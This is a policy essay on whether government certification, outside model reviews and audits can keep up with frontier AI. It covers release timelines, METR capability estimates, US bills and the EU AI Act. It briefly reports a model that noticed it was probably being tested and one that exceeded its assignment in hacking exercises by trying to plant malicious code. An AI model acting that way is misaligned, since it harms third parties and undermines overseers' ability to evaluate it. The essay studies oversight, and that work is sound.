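# Whether government certification, outside model reviews and committee audits can keep pace with AI development

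## What the three tools are and what keeping pace would mean

AI developers release new models every few months, and legislatures take far longer to write rules for them. Scholars call this lag the pacing problem. People who want outside checks on AI, either before new laws pass or in addition to them, usually propose one of three tools: government certification, outside reviews of models, or audits by expert committees and similar bodies.

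Two OpenAI releases in 2026 show the pace that each of the three tools has to match. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute and the research organisation Apollo Research tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and that OpenAI released the model on 3 September. OpenAI released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, as Rojas reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026). An outside finding about GPT-6 Astra therefore described OpenAI's newest top model for 75 days at most.

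### From training to replacement

Astra is a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as near that level if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. A model can therefore drop out of the category without changing, once others move more than a year ahead.

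To make one, the developer collects and filters a very large body of data and trains the model on it, adjusting the billions of numbers (the parameters, or weights) that determine how the model behaves. A second stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for solving problems. In OpenAI's recent models, this stage also teaches the model to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. During training, the developer saves snapshots of the model, called checkpoints. Outsiders who test a model before release test a checkpoint, which may differ from the version the public gets.

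Employees start using the model before customers do. At OpenAI, Astra models first had to pass an evaluation that could block internal use, then went through a period of restricted access before staff could use them widely as coding agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own). Things can already go wrong at this stage. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that agents taking a hacking test broke into a third party's systems. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, to tighten its controls. A reviewer who arrives the week before release is therefore too late to catch some of the risks.

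Release is gradual, and a model's uses can change afterwards. The Next Web (2026) reported that Astra went first to a limited set of organisations and that paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days. On 29 September, 26 days after release, OpenAI updated the system card to add "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, according to the card's change log.

Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone can copy and run the models and nobody can recall them. An outsider's objection must therefore come before publication to prevent anything.

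An outsider could step in at several points, then: during training, to inspect security and records; at a late checkpoint, to test the model; at the decision to release; and after release, to see what has changed. Five organisations come up most often in this work:

- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), now lists it as the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.
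- AISI, the AI Security Institute, is its counterpart in the UK government.
- METR is an independent non-profit that measures, among other things, how long a task an AI model can complete without help.
- AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, develops methods and standards for auditing AI companies. Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, works there.
- The EU AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act.

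### Four kinds of check

The three tools are really four, because "committee audit" covers both an outside audit of a company and a standing committee that reviews the company's decisions. The four differ in who does the work, what they examine, what they compare it with, and whether the result is binding.

Certification is a formal statement, by a government or a body it has approved, that a product or organisation meets a written standard. The certifier's decision is yes or no. The European Union uses a procedure called conformity assessment to show that a product meets the law before it is sold. For some products the maker can carry out the assessment alone, while others need a notified body, an organisation that a member state has approved for the task. Certification can have more legal force than the other tools because a statute can forbid developers to sell a product without a certificate.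 If a certificate is voluntary, its influence depends on how much customers value it.

In an outside model review, people who do not work for the developer test a particular model; they may come from a government institute, a non-profit or a specialist firm. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three forms. In an independent evaluation, the outsiders apply their own methods to an early checkpoint. In a methodology review, they check the developer's experiments without repeating them. For example, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible, to see how far a malicious user could get. Outsiders spent several weeks reviewing that work, and OpenAI recorded which of their recommendations it adopted and why it declined the rest. In the third form, specialists probe the model. For GPT-5, a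 panel of experts tried their own biology scenarios on a version that refused no requests, and scored how much it would help a novice.

Model reviews have no agreed pass mark. Testers compare a model with its predecessors, with human experts, or with thresholds the developer set. For example, OpenAI's safety policy rates a model "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Applying a threshold also requires a good test, and *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US advocacy group, calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessors want to measure.

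A model review does not usually bind the developer either. CAISI works through voluntary agreements. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and developers frequently handed over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. That access is unusually deep, but the resulting changes are what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements". In OpenAI's arrangements with private testers, most of the obligations fall on the testers, who sign non-disclosure agreements and let OpenAI review and approve what they publish.

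A company audit is an outside examination of a developer's safety practices, records and claims. Brundage and colleagues distinguish verification from evaluation. Verification means confirming a specific claim, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a system or an organisation. Their auditors would do both, with access to confidential information such as governance records, training processes and staff interviews. They would compare their findings with the company's own stated policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. The audit would cover the whole company because even a flawless model can be stored in a poorly secured data centre, and a model never released to customers can still do harm inside the firm.

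How much an audit can establish depends on how thoroughly the auditors investigate, and the paper grades this in four levels of assurance. An audit produces an opinion that has no legal force of its own. A regulator, insurer, customer or the company's board then decides what to do about it.

A review committee is a standing group of directors or experts that examines a developer's models or safety decisions and advises or decides on them. It usually considers whether to release a particular model now with the proposed safeguards. Its members apply the company's policy or their own judgement, and the company's rules or the law determine their authority, which can range from a veto to nonbinding advice. The groups that OpenAI lists include an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI and a network of physicians, both of which are advisory.

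Usage is looser than these definitions. CDT treats assessing, evaluating, auditing and verifying as closely related forms of third-party assessment, and a news story about an "audit" of a model may describe a week of testing. It helps to check in each case what the outsiders examined and who had to consider their findings.

### Four tests of keeping pace

"Keeping pace" also covers several things, and a tool can manage one without managing another. Four tests separate them.

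Keeping pace depends partly on whether the rules exist in time. A certifier needs a standard before it can certify anything. Auditors need one too, although they can start by checking a company against its own promises. Testers can start with only access and a method, which is one reason model reviews got going first. For example, OpenAI's experts scored GPT-5, released in August 2025, for "uplift", the help a model gives a person beyond what they could manage without it. NIST's draft guide to evaluating uplift is open for public comment until 22 February 2027, about eighteen months after that release, and the final version can only come later.

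To keep pace, a review must finish before the harm it is meant to prevent can occur. For misuse by the public, the deadline is the day of release. For theft of the model, it falls during training, and for an open-weight model it is publication, after which the model cannot be withdrawn. A review can start on time and find a real problem, yet still not cover the version that is released. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that AISI identified a problem with the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026, and that OpenAI said it had fixed the problem but AISI could not properly test the final configuration.

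A hurried review can also meet the deadline but establish little. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that, under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. Apollo had three days with Astra and saw little misbehaviour, but Astra often remarked in its chain of thought that it was probably in a test. Because of these remarks and the short window, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model either way.

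To keep pace, a tool must produce findings that stay true long enough to be useful. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks" because of a material change, meaning a change to the model, its safeguards or its use that is large enough to make the earlier finding unreliable. How a model responds to a certain kind of attack may change with the next update, whereas the way a company handles safety complaints probably changes over years, which gives a company audit an advantage over a test of one model. How long a finding must stay true also depends on who is using it. A board deciding about a release needs it to hold for a few days, while a hospital signing a two-year contract needs it to hold much longer.

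Keeping pace requires that someone can act on what a review finds. AISI put Astra through simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond its assignment, with actions such as trying to slip malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. OpenAI published these results in its system card on the day of release. They were useful to customers, but the decision to release remained OpenAI's. Developers do sometimes act voluntarily, and Brundage and colleagues cite cases in which CAISI and AISI found safety problems that the developers dealt with before launch. But a reviewer with no power to delay a release cannot make a developer act if the developer disagrees.

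A tool can pass one test and fail another because different people control each of them. Legislators and standards bodies decide when rules arrive. The developer decides when outsiders get access, and its release schedule largely determines how long their findings stay current. The power to act comes from a statute, a contract or a company's charter. A government institute can therefore test a model quickly but have no say over its release. A certifier with full legal authority can issue a certificate for a version that few people still use. An internal committee with a veto could stop a launch the same evening if staff had told it about the problem.

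Improving one of them can also make another worse. Suppose reviewers had spent the code's 20 business days reviewing GPT-6 Astra. If they had started on the day of release, they would have finished around the end of September, just after OpenAI deployed the model in always-on agents and about seven weeks before its successor came out. If they had insisted on reviewing the final version before release, the release would have been delayed by four weeks.

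## The argument that lawmakers are too slow for AI

Most people who propose certificates, model reviews or audits for AI expect legislators to be late with binding rules. That expectation did not begin with AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. Society cannot tell what harm a technology will do while it is still young and cheap to change, and by the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

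Writers on the pacing problem usually cite the US legal scholar Gary Marchant's 2011 work. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) take up Marchant's idea but think delay is only part of the problem. In their view, legislatures and regulators also lack the technical knowledge to turn what the public wants into workable requirements, so more time alone would not be enough.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, calls the difficulty of keeping up with AI the Red Queen problem in *The three challenges of AI regulation* (Brookings Institution, 2023). The name comes from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which the Red Queen tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can to stay where she is. Wheeler partly blames the style of US regulation, because Congress learned to prescribe methods in detail when industries changed slowly. He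 would give a specialised agency more freedom to adjust.

The best-known recent version comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that AI models could hardly produce one sensible line of code four years earlier and now do most of the programming at the leading AI developers. Congress can take several years to act on anything, and Amodei worries that even the policies now under way are "at least a year out of step". Anthropic published its own legislative proposal alongside the essay, so he has an interest in the matter.

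Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. What AI can do changes substantially within months.
2. Legislatures take years to pass a law, and agencies need more time to put it into effect.
3. Lawmakers cannot make up the difference by starting early, because they cannot foresee which risks will matter.
4. Statutes will therefore usually fit AI as it was a year or more ago.
5. Certifiers, testers and auditors can move faster, so they should do what statutes cannot do in time.

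Amodei accepts most of this argument but does not want outside checks to replace legislation. His essay calls for a law modelled on US aviation regulation, which would require testing by qualified third parties and let the government block a release. The testers would work quickly, but they would still get their authority from Congress.

### How fast AI is changing

METR estimates the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to models, and fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the time a person needs. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that the 80% horizon, which METR reads from the same curve, is always much shorter.

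METR estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had a 50% horizon of 6 hours 34 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released about two months later in February 2026, reached 11 hours 59 minutes, a rise of 82%. The 80% horizon rose only 27%, from 55 minutes to 1 hour 10 minutes. Which horizon matters more depends on the risk. A hospital that lets an agent work unsupervised needs the reliability that the 80% horizon measures, but an attacker who can try a hundred times can succeed with a less reliable agent.

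The trend is steadier over a longer period. METR found in March 2025 that the leading model's horizon had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2024. At that rate, the horizon grows about sixfold in 18 months.

Newer models are harder to place on the scale. In January 2026, METR raised the number of test tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which is still few for judging a model with a 12-hour horizon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR report, finds that the capabilities most useful for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. This makes it harder to draft a statute that includes a capability threshold.

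AI progress may be speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

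But the estimate depends on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR says Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would explain the drop. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly.

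METR tentatively attributes about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI assistance, and it saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not work on its assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is similarly alarmed but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck.

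The argument that lawmakers are too slow does not depend on AI progress accelerating, because a doubling every seven months is already fast compared with a legislative session. If progress is accelerating, a legislature that takes as long as it did last time will fall further behind.

### How fast lawmakers have moved

The table starts with the release of ChatGPT, which made AI a political subject, and counts from that day to the nearest month.

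| Date | Event | Months since ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 0 |
| 7 February 2024 | A California senator introduces SB 1047 | 14 |
| 29 September 2024 | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | 22 |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | 34 |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act | about 36 |
| Early 2026 | Illinois passes SB 315 | about 40 |
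| 4 June 2026 | Two members of Congress publish a draft, the Great American AI Act | 42 |
| 23 July 2026 | They introduce part of it as H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act | 44 |
| By 4 December 2026 | One of them brings forward a revised FRONTIER Act | 48 |
| 3 January 2027 | The current Congress ends and its unpassed bills lapse | 49 |

Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* (2026) cites the gap between ChatGPT and SB 53 as evidence that governments move slowly. SB 53 is a fairly light law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, yet it still came 34 months after ChatGPT. At METR's older doubling rate, the leading model's time horizon would have grown about 29-fold in that time.

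Much of that time passed before California's legislature started work on a bill, however, and a veto added another year. Fourteen months went by before anyone introduced SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models write safety protocols and hire outside auditors. Legislators then passed it in under seven months, but Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 was signed less than nine months after its introduction in January 2025. A state legislature that wants an AI law can evidently finish one in less than a year.

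Congress has been slower, although it began quickly. On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published their 269-page draft for comment (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). It would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Some Republicans disliked it too, including Representative Chip Roy, who called overriding state law a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

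The sponsors responded by taking out the part on frontier models and introducing it as a separate bill. A forum post, *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, observes that going from a draft to a formal bill in seven weeks is fast for Congress on any subject. H.R. 9925 would require the largest developers to undergo outside audits, among other things.

Progress on the bill then slowed. The House referred it to two committees on the day of its introduction, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) recorded no further step as of 9 September. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that co-sponsor Suhas Subramanyam was pressing in August for a September committee session to amend the bill and vote on it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 AI bills committees approved over the summer had reached the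 House floor by 17 September.

Disputes over jurisdiction are one reason for the delay. Several committees have a claim on AI, and each has an incentive to resist a process it does not lead. *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that such disputes, along with the ordinary pace of legislating, had left Congress without a consensus bill in late November. A special committee could avoid these disputes, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some Democrats who expect to lead committees next year have been lobbying against one.

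By 4 December Trahan had a revised FRONTIER Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Obernolte was still in talks but had not formally joined it. Two rival bills had appeared the same week: the SAFE AI Act, a draft with sponsors from both parties, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would give the government power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

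All of these bills will lapse unless Congress passes them within weeks. The 119th Congress ends at noon on 3 January 2027, and no bill carries over into the next. A member can reintroduce the same text, but it gets a new number and starts again in committee, so H.R. 9925's five months in the House will not count procedurally. The drafting and negotiations will still be useful, and the politics may be easier. Democrats will hold both chambers, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate.

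Putting a law into effect can take months more after it passes. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, lists three sets of rules that a new Commerce Department official would have to write under H.R. 9925, each within 180 days. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the law passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the draft's biggest problem. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra after 75 days, and at that pace it could replace a model about seven times in 18 months.

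### Objections to the argument

The timetable leaves out law that already exists. Wheeler points out that statutes against fraud and discrimination cover scams and biased hiring with or without AI. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said in 2023 that "there is no AI exemption to the laws on the books." Companies also owe a duty of care under the common law, meaning that they must look for the harm their products could do and try to reduce it. This duty stays current more easily than a statute because courts ask what a reasonable company would have done at the time, and the answer changes as the industry learns, without new legislation.

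The weakness of such law is that it mostly applies after harm has happened. Courts often hear the case years later and usually award money, which is a poor remedy for a biological attack. The duty of care does not entitle outsiders to test a model before its release. It can also be unclear who is at fault when an agent does something that nobody told it to do. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors seem to think that existing law leaves a gap here, because their draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Existing law therefore weakens the claim that AI is outpacing all regulation, but it does much less about the dangers that model reviews and audits are meant to catch.

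Another objection is that governments are slow only when they have little desire to act. The Trump administration has acted quickly on AI several times. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that in June 2026 it both issued an executive order on voluntary security assessments and required export licences for two families of Anthropic models. On 29 October, the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials considered a former executive of Megaspeed, a major customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, to be a Chinese intelligence asset. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule on AI chips 18 days later, on 16 November.

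The June order explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing before release. By December, Hashim and colleagues were describing the administration's practice as approval before release in all but name. A White House body called the SI Force has also told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. These changes took about six months, and Congress passed no law on frontier models in that time.

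SB 1047 also counts against the argument that lawmakers are too slow. California's legislature passed the bill, which would have required annual outside audits from 1 January 2026, a year before the White House's deadline, but the governor vetoed it.

People who believe in the pacing problem can reasonably reply that the quick actions came from the executive branch and depended on power it already had. Export controls are fast because Congress gave the Commerce Department broad authority over exports before anyone had thought of applying it to language models. Officials can also withdraw an order as quickly as they can issue one, and nobody has to follow a voluntary framework.

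A second difficulty with relying on political will is that it tends to arrive after something has gone wrong. Subramanyam proposed adding rules on containing models to H.R. 9925 after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Trahan wants Congress to act before the next major incident, according to a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Legislating after the event may be tolerable when society can absorb a harm once and learn from it, but it is not tolerable when the harm is a catastrophe.

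I think unwillingness and slowness can both explain the same delay, since a legislature can be unwilling to act for fourteen months and then slow for another nine.

The right remedy depends on why Congress is slow. If it is slow by nature, it should delegate power in advance to someone faster, but if it is merely reluctant, a private substitute could make things worse by giving it an excuse not to act. Wheeler quotes Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, who said that nobody in government could get AI oversight right and that he would rather have the companies set reasonable boundaries themselves. Wheeler replies that technology companies have had such freedom for 20 years, and that the results include invasions of privacy and the spread of misinformation.

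Some legal scholars object to the idea that law is in a race with technology. *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), by the Australian scholar Lyria Bennett Moses, identifies four problems that new technology can cause. It can make possible new conduct that may need a new rule, leave people uncertain how an old rule applies, make an old rule cover too much or too little, or make a rule obsolete. Where none of these happens, existing law continues to work and has nothing to catch up with.

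AI offers examples of each. Developers can now build a model that helps people make biological weapons, and few older rules require anyone to test for that. When an autonomous agent commits a break-in, it is uncertain who is responsible. Export rules written for physical goods are an imperfect fit for a file of model parameters. Other rules may become obsolete. Amodei's example is that drug regulators may keep asking for animal tests after computer simulation has become good enough to replace some of them.

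The claim that "the law is behind on AI" is too vague to be much use, because the four problems need different remedies. A court or an agency can often clear up uncertainty without waiting for a legislature, and only some of the gaps need a statute. Compulsory testing before release does need one, at least where no agency already has the authority to require it. This objection therefore narrows the pacing argument, but the argument still applies to frontier models.

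### The evidence dilemma

The obvious remedy for slow lawmaking is to start earlier, and the usual objection is that early rules can lock in the wrong requirements. Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected AI to create biological and autonomy risks but did not know what form they would take or how best to test for them. A law written then might have produced pointless paperwork and missed the largest dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws first, to gather evidence for stricter laws later.

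Newsom gave a related reason for vetoing SB 1047, which applied to the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might turn out just as dangerous. That objection looks less decisive two years later, because Amodei's 2026 proposal also begins with models above a threshold of computing power, and the White House now wants the outside audits that SB 1047 would have required. The bill may have become outdated in some other way, but this can't be checked because it never took effect.

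AI changes so quickly that a government that acts too soon may entrench ineffective policies, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this the evidence dilemma. It is close to Collingridge's dilemma but emphasizes what lawmakers know when they have to choose.

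Their answer is to use the law to gather evidence. Under SB 53, developers design their own safety practices, since they have most of the technical expertise, but must disclose what they do. Government bodies then check the companies' claims about risks and how well the safeguards work. What officials learn can inform later legislation. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

This is a sensible response to uncertainty, and it remains useful as models change because the statute does not need to name the right test for next year's model. However, it depends heavily on officials being able to verify what a company discloses, since otherwise they have to trust the company. Singer and colleagues acknowledge that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. Their report also leaves officials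 with hard choices about which companies to cover and how much detail to demand.

Gathering evidence first also means legislating twice. Early in 2026, responding to another Amodei essay, Transformer pointed out that Amodei expected powerful AI within one or two years. It questioned why binding rules would take less than a year when a light transparency law had taken three. By June Amodei had moved most of the way towards Transformer's position and was calling for compulsory testing, saying the risks had become clear. Six months later, Congress has passed neither a federal transparency law nor a testing law for frontier models, which supports the objection.

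Some critics worry instead that alarm about falling behind will lead to bad rules. R Street's *The Hickenlooper AI Auditing Bill*, published in 2024 by a US think tank that favours limited government, warns that rigid audit mandates could hold back innovation by requiring costly, open-ended paperwork. It adds that auditing an algorithm is much more subjective than auditing accounts, because no yes-or-no measure can establish the correct amount of safety or privacy. Officials could also use a vague standard to put political pressure on developers.

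R Street prefers what it calls soft law, meaning voluntary standards, guidance and best practices that experts can revise without going back to a legislature. It praised a Senate bill that would have had NIST write voluntary guidelines for AI auditors, and warned that such guidelines could become more political and less flexible if they were made enforceable.

Soft law is fast enough, but developers can ignore it when they are under commercial pressure, which is when the guidance would matter most. R Street was also writing in 2024, before models were finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. These new capabilities strengthen the case for binding rules on a few severe risks. But they don't make audits less subjective, and a hurried statute could still require auditors to certify things that nobody knows how to measure.

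Slow government can also restrict too much, as R Street fears. Amodei, who wants stricter rules for frontier models, is more worried about regulators holding back the medicines that AI may help to discover. A drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and a surge in candidates could overwhelm it. Delay keeps a new drug off the market because a company may not sell it until the regulator approves it. In most places a developer may release a new AI model unless someone forbids it, so models can come out before regulators act. If Congress made approval compulsory for AI models, as the MONITOR Act would, slow reviews would delay their release too.

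The SAFE AI Act would also give regulators some control over the speed of AI development, which they are trying to match. CAISI could require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs to development. It could also require a specified level of human oversight, which according to Hashim and colleagues would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. To enforce limits on capability growth, regulators would have to measure capabilities well enough to know when a company had exceeded its limit.

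## Government certification, from statute to certificate

Before anyone can issue an AI certificate, a standards body has to specify what to check, and someone has to approve the people who will do the checking. If the certificate is compulsory, a legislature has to pass a law first. The European Union has tried this on a larger scale than any other government. The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and more than five and a half years later, no company has to certify an AI system under it yet.

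The Act mostly regulates AI according to how it is used. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and places few requirements on most systems. Its heaviest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider (the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) must show through a conformity assessment that it meets those requirements.

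| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| May 2023 | The Commission requests technical standards, due in April 2025 |
| 9 December 2023 | Parliament and Council agree on the text |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| Second quarter of 2025 | The Commission issues a new request for standards, due in August 2026 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin, and member states are due to have named their authorities |
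| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the "digital omnibus", which would postpone the high-risk rules |
| July 2026 | The first standard appears, and the omnibus enters into force on the 27th |
| 2 August 2026 | The original start date for most high-risk rules passes |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules start for listed uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

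### Which systems count as high-risk

A system can be high-risk because of its use. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas of use, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. A provider can claim an exemption for a system that performs only a minor task, such as improving work a person has already finished, but must document the reasons and register the system.

A system can also be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device. This applies if the AI is a safety component (or is itself the product) and existing product law requires an outside assessment. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who work at Germany's national accreditation body, which checks the competence of assessors, criticise the second condition in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. They object that adding AI can make a product more dangerous,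 but the product's old risk class still decides whether the AI counts as high-risk. For example, an error in custom-made diagnostic software could kill a patient, but EU law exempts most custom-made devices from outside assessment, so the high-risk rules don't cover the AI in them either.

### Writing the standards

The Act states its requirements in general terms. For example, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act gives no figure. Harmonised standards, written by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC at the Commission's request, are meant to supply the detail. A provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity: authorities must assume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Providers may ignore the standards, but then they must prove compliance another way.

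The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation to national officials, lists five main standards: a trustworthiness framework, risk management, quality management, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. CEN and CENELEC adopted the quality management standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. This was about 15 months after the original deadline for the whole set. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first standard published in support of the Act.

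EN 18286 covers how a provider governs, documents and controls the development of its AI systems. It will help a company organise its work, but it does not specify how accurate a hiring tool must be.

More staff would only partly fix the delay, because representatives of companies, researchers, consumers and campaign groups from more than 20 countries have to agree on the content. The standards are also the first of their kind, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard before. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the final vote and publish a draft if it does well in its public consultation. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this measure exceptional and temporary. They leave any comments from the consultation for the next version, so the first companies to adopt a standard may be using a text with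 known faults.

A published standard gives the presumption of conformity only after the European Commission has reviewed it against the Act and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. CEN-CENELEC did not mention such a listing for EN 18286 in its July announcement.

### Approving the assessors

Notified bodies need approval from a national authority, which verifies that an applicant meets the Act's requirements and then notifies the Commission and the other member states. Only bodies that have gone through this procedure may carry out assessments under the Act, according to Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Some countries were late in setting up an authority. A week before the deadline of 2 August 2025, not every member state had formally named its authorities, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*.

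Few bodies, if any, can have full approval under the AI Act yet. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, wrote in May 2026 that the approval procedures could start only after further EU and national legal acts, perhaps in early 2027. If that is right, no medical-device body has full approval yet. In October 2025, the association had already warned of a shortage of assessors (Taylor, 2025, *Euro Roundup*). It now expects bottlenecks as the 2028 deadline approaches, because the assessors must be approved and the devices assessed in the time that remains.

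The omnibus temporarily allows bodies that already assess products such as medical devices to assess the AI in them too, under certain conditions, but they must apply for full approval by 28 January 2028. The preamble describes this power as lasting 18 months from July 2026. On that reading, it would expire about six months before the rules for AI in products begin.

Each applicant must also state which kinds of AI it is competent to assess, using a new list of codes. The list has separate codes for systems that process images, for generative AI and for "emerging" technologies, which include AI agents. The Commission can add codes without a new law, so it can update at least this part of the system as the technology changes.

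### Assessing, marking and registering

For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, the provider assesses itself. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants or marking exams checks its own quality management and technical documentation, and no notified body takes part. For the eighth area, biometric systems such as facial recognition, providers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards (or substitute specifications from the Commission). Otherwise they need a notified body.

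AI in a regulated product goes through the assessment that the product's own law requires. This often involves a notified body, although some laws let a manufacturer assess itself if it has fully applied harmonised standards. Under the omnibus, the manufacturer can do so only if it has also applied standards or specifications covering the AI Act's requirements. When those standards are late, more manufacturers need a notified body, which worsens the shortage of assessors.

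After the assessment, the provider signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product meets its rules. Providers of most Annex III systems must also register them in an EU database. A notified body's certificate can last up to four years for an Annex III system and up to five for AI in a product. Substantial modifications require a new assessment, except for certain changes that the provider planned in advance.

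Two systems with the same CE mark under the Act may therefore have had very different scrutiny, and buyers of hiring software will usually rely on the seller's own assessment.

### What the digital omnibus changed

In its digital omnibus proposal of November 2025, the European Commission blamed problems implementing the high-risk rules on delays in setting up authorities, assessment bodies and standards. It proposed that the rules apply six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with a final deadline that would hold even if they were not.

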